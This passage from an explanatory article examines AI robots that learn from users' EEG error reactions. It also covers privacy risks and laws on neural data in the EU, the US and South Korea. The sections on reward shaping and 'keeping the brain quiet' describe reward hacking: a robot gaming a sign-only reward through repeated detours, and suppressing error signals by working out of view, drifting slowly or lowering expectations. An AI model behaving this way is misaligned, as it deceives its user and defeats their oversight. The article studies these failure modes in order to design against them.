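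Using the RPE itself as the AI's reward is simpler, but the AI may then confuse means with ends. Someone who sees a robot turn on the tap may be pleased because water will follow. If the robot treats that approval as a reward for turning on taps, it may keep turning them on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses this mistake in AI systems that learn from human judgements, and proves that in one simple example even slight confusion can make the AI act severely against the person's interests.

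In theory, the RPE avoids this problem because it subtracts the value the person already expected. If the person's values stay fixed, this is potential shaping again, and the extra terms cancel over a whole route. The protection fails if the decoder detects only whether each RPE is positive or negative. Suppose putting the glass back on the shelf lowers the person's expectation by 0.6, and each of three steps back towards them raises it by 0.2. The full RPEs add up to zero, so the detour earns nothing. But if the robot gets 1 for every positive reaction and −1 for every negative one, each detour earns it 2 points, and it could earn more by repeating the detour than by delivering the water. The person's expectations would presumably fall after a few rounds, which is another way the assumption of fixed values can fail.

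KAIST describes NVA more cautiously than this. An RPE prompts the AI to look for another goal, and KAIST didn't mention using it as a reward.

### Errors nobody notices

People can't react to a mistake they haven't noticed. If a robot fills a glass from a tap with lead pipes, a drinker who doesn't know about the pipes sees water come from the tap as expected. The drinker's reward prediction error (RPE) and state prediction error (SPE) are both close to zero, as they would be if the water were safe.

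The absence of an alarm is less informative when users miss errors. For example, a robot might err in 5% of its steps, with a decoder that catches 80% of the errors its user notices and correctly passes 80% of good steps. If the user notices every error, a step that triggers no alarm has a 1.3% chance of being wrong. If the user notices half of them, the chance is 3.2%. If the user never notices a certain kind of error, the absence of an alarm doesn't change the probability of that error.

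Learning from reactions also changes which errors remain. If a robot makes 100 errors a month and its user notices 50, training might remove 45 of those 50. The user's reactions would then fall by 90%, which would look like an excellent result, but total errors would fall by only 45%. The user wouldn't notice 50 of the 55 remaining errors.

People can also react to a correct action because they don't understand it. A patient whose pharmacy has switched brands may see an unfamiliar pill and think it is the wrong medicine. The reaction is useful if it prompts the robot to explain, but dangerous if the robot fetches the old pills as well. The problem probably gets worse as the AI's work gets harder. Most adults can judge whether they got the right drink, but far fewer could watch an AI reorganise their taxes and react at the right moment.

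### The incentive to keep the brain quiet

An AI that is penalised whenever a decoder detects an error can improve its score by serving the person better or by making errors harder to detect. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the general problem that people and AI systems tend to maximise a stand-in for a value once it becomes the main objective. The paper cites a 2002 proposal to program a superintelligence to maximise human happiness, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's question of how such a program would measure its success. Zhu similarly says that a system that maximised activity in the brain's reward areas might push people towards things that feel good now but harm them later.

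A robot penalized for causing error signals could avoid them by always doing what its user expects, even when another action would be better. Suppose tap water is worth 1 and has a state prediction error (SPE) of 0.2, while colder water from the fridge is worth 1.2 and has an SPE of 0.85. If the robot's score is the value of the drink minus half the SPE, the tap water scores 0.90 and the fridge water 0.775, so the robot would bring the worse drink because it is less surprising.

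Other ways to quiet the signal are closer to deception. The robot could work in another room. It could let a plan drift slowly away from what the user wanted, since a total RPE of −0.95 spread evenly over 50 steps is −0.019 per step, far too small to decode. It could also disappoint the user until their expectations fell. If the user expects a drink worth 0.95, water worth 1 produces an RPE of 0.05, but if they have learned to expect 0.20, the same water produces an RPE of 0.80. The robot wouldn't have to plan any of this, because training that rewards quiet signals could reinforce such behaviour whenever it occurred by chance.

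The risk depends on how the AI uses the signal. In the robot-arm studies from Korea University, the arm earned a bonus when the decoder rated an error unlikely, so a quiet signal directly increased its reward. An AI can instead treat the signal as evidence about what the person wants, as the robot in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats a person's actions. Its score then depends on whether the person gets the drink they wanted, and hiding a reaction only deprives it of useful information. Zhu recommends this approach, with a separate statement from the designer of what counts as a good result. NVA's correction step, as KAIST describes it, also seems to use the signal as evidence. But KAIST didn't say what the AI is rewarded for, and it judged the models in its simulations partly by how well they reduced mismatches.

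A designer could also avoid pushing the signal to zero. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who described achieving a goal as keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. A robot built on that principle might allow occasional surprises as long as the user got good drinks on time and rarely overruled it.

### Asking before acting

The most practical response to these problems is for the system to ask a question when it detects a reaction, and for the person to answer deliberately. Nguyen and Mayer's cleaning robot, which gives a soft chime and waits, is a version of this, but it would read the answer from the EEG too. A spoken answer would protect the host with the wine, who could say "leave it", and the smoker, whom the system could at least remind of the morning's instruction. The person could also explain the reaction, which an RPE can't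 do.

Questions take time, however. The decoder in the earlier example, with 80% sensitivity and specificity, raised 230 alarms in 1,000 steps, and 40 of those alarms were real. A robot that asked about each alarm would ask nearly six questions for every error it found. The robot would do better to ask only when the next step is hard to undo, or when the person's behaviour also suggests a problem. Asking also doesn't help with errors the person never notices, because those errors don't trigger a question.

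Confirmation is also hardest for the people brain signals could help most, those who can't easily speak or move. Many can still answer yes or no slowly, for example with a switch or their eyes. Waiting for an answer may be worthwhile when the robot is about to change its goal, but probably not every time it chooses between the tap and the fridge.

### A reaction nobody can withhold

People normally decide which of their reactions to share. An employee, for example, can keep quiet about a manager's bad idea. KAIST describes the signals that NVA uses as arising unconsciously, so the user produces them without effort. The user can take off the cap, but can't choose which reactions the system records while it is on. Someone who agrees to wear the cap therefore consents to share much more than someone who presses a button marked "wrong".

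The recording can also contain information unrelated to the AI's mistakes. Microsoft Research Asia uses EEG to detect seizures, classify sleep stages and reconstruct videos that people are watching. Recordings from a factory robot's supervisor might therefore show signs of epilepsy, or that the supervisor was falling asleep. In the interview with Mi-jeong Kim, Dongsheng Li stressed that EEG analysis doesn't mean reading all of a person's thoughts. The study of moral comments supports this, since its decoder couldn't distinguish agreement from disagreement.

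A decoder with poor single-trial accuracy can still threaten privacy, because someone who wants to learn a secret can test for it repeatedly, whereas a robot has to interpret a single reaction immediately. If a decoder were right 60% of the time about whether a person recognised a face, and its mistakes were independent, the majority result of 101 tests would be right about 98% of the time. An AI that chooses what its user sees could spread those tests over several weeks.

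Future discoveries could reveal new signals in existing brain datasets, which Donoso considers an advantage of this kind of data. It also means that nobody could have told the people in those datasets everything they were agreeing to disclose. A system could reduce this risk by decoding each reaction on the device, keeping only the label and deleting the EEG, but developers would then have less data for improving the decoder.

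### The law on neural data

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which governments can use as a basis for national rules (UN News, *Mind over machine*, 2025). According to a guide from UNESCO's national commissions, neurotechnology at work should be opt-in, workers should be able to opt out at any time, and employers shouldn't use neural data for purposes the workers haven't agreed to. Healthy children shouldn't use neurotechnology to improve their performance. Devices such as earbuds with neural sensors, the form that Yansen Wang expects everyday devices to take, should have simple opt-out features. The recommendation also applies to data such as eye movements when someone could use them to infer a mental state, so a system that replaced the electrodes with a camera would still be covered.

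The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It is uncertain whether the ban covers error reactions, because neither its text nor the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* mentions them.

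The guidelines, which aren't binding, suggest that it probably does. They interpret the ban as covering intentions as well as emotions, call for a broad reading of both, and list EEG among the biometric data a system might use. Their examples of emotions include surprise and satisfaction. They also treat a system that infers students' interest and attention as prohibited, which is close to inferring whether a student expected what a tutor just did. A company could argue that an SPE is a step in the brain's learning and can occur without any feeling of surprise. Even if that's right, NVA uses the signal to work out what a person intended, so the company would still have to explain why the ban on inferring intentions doesn't apply.

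If the ban does apply, it affects two of KAIST's five proposed uses. A school in the EU couldn't require students to use a tutor that reads their error reactions, although a student might use one privately at home. A factory could rely on the safety exception only to protect life and health, for instance to stop a robot arm when a worker sees it swing the wrong way. Using the same reactions to make the robot more efficient wouldn't qualify. The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly enough to include cars, so the ban would protect a taxi driver but not a private motorist. Medical care robots fall outside the ban. Emotion recognition in the home is legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk.

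In the United States, legal protection for neural data depends on the state. Colorado and California passed laws on it in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026 (Pluribus News, *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*). A Delaware bill had passed the legislature but was still unsigned when that article was published. All five states class neural data as sensitive, and Vermont's law requires consent and limits what companies can use the data for (Cooley, *From Maple to Mind Taps*, 2026). Vermont's law doesn't take effect until January 2028 (Feedbagel, *Vermont Brings the Total to 23 State Comprehensive Privacy Laws*, 2026).

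Connecticut's law, most of which took effect in July 2026, defines neural data as any information generated by measuring the activity of a person's central nervous system (Spivack and Victory, 2025, *Neural Data State Tracker Chart*). NVA's recordings clearly fit that definition, and the decoder's labels probably do too. States disagree more about inferences from other sources. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* reports that some proposals cover information derived from behaviour while others exclude it. Different rules could therefore apply to a robot that infers its user's disapproval from a frown and one that decodes it from EEG.

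NVA's recordings would fall first under South Korean law if the team made them at KAIST. In its release, KAIST didn't describe the participants' consent or say whether the recordings left the country, which matters because the project has partners in Daejeon and Shanghai. When discussing possible new research partners in South Korea, Dongsheng Li told Mi-jeong Kim that international projects have to consider national limits on sending EEG data abroad. Partners can sometimes work around such limits by training a decoder where the recordings are and sharing only the trained model, although the model can also retain information about the people whose data trained it.
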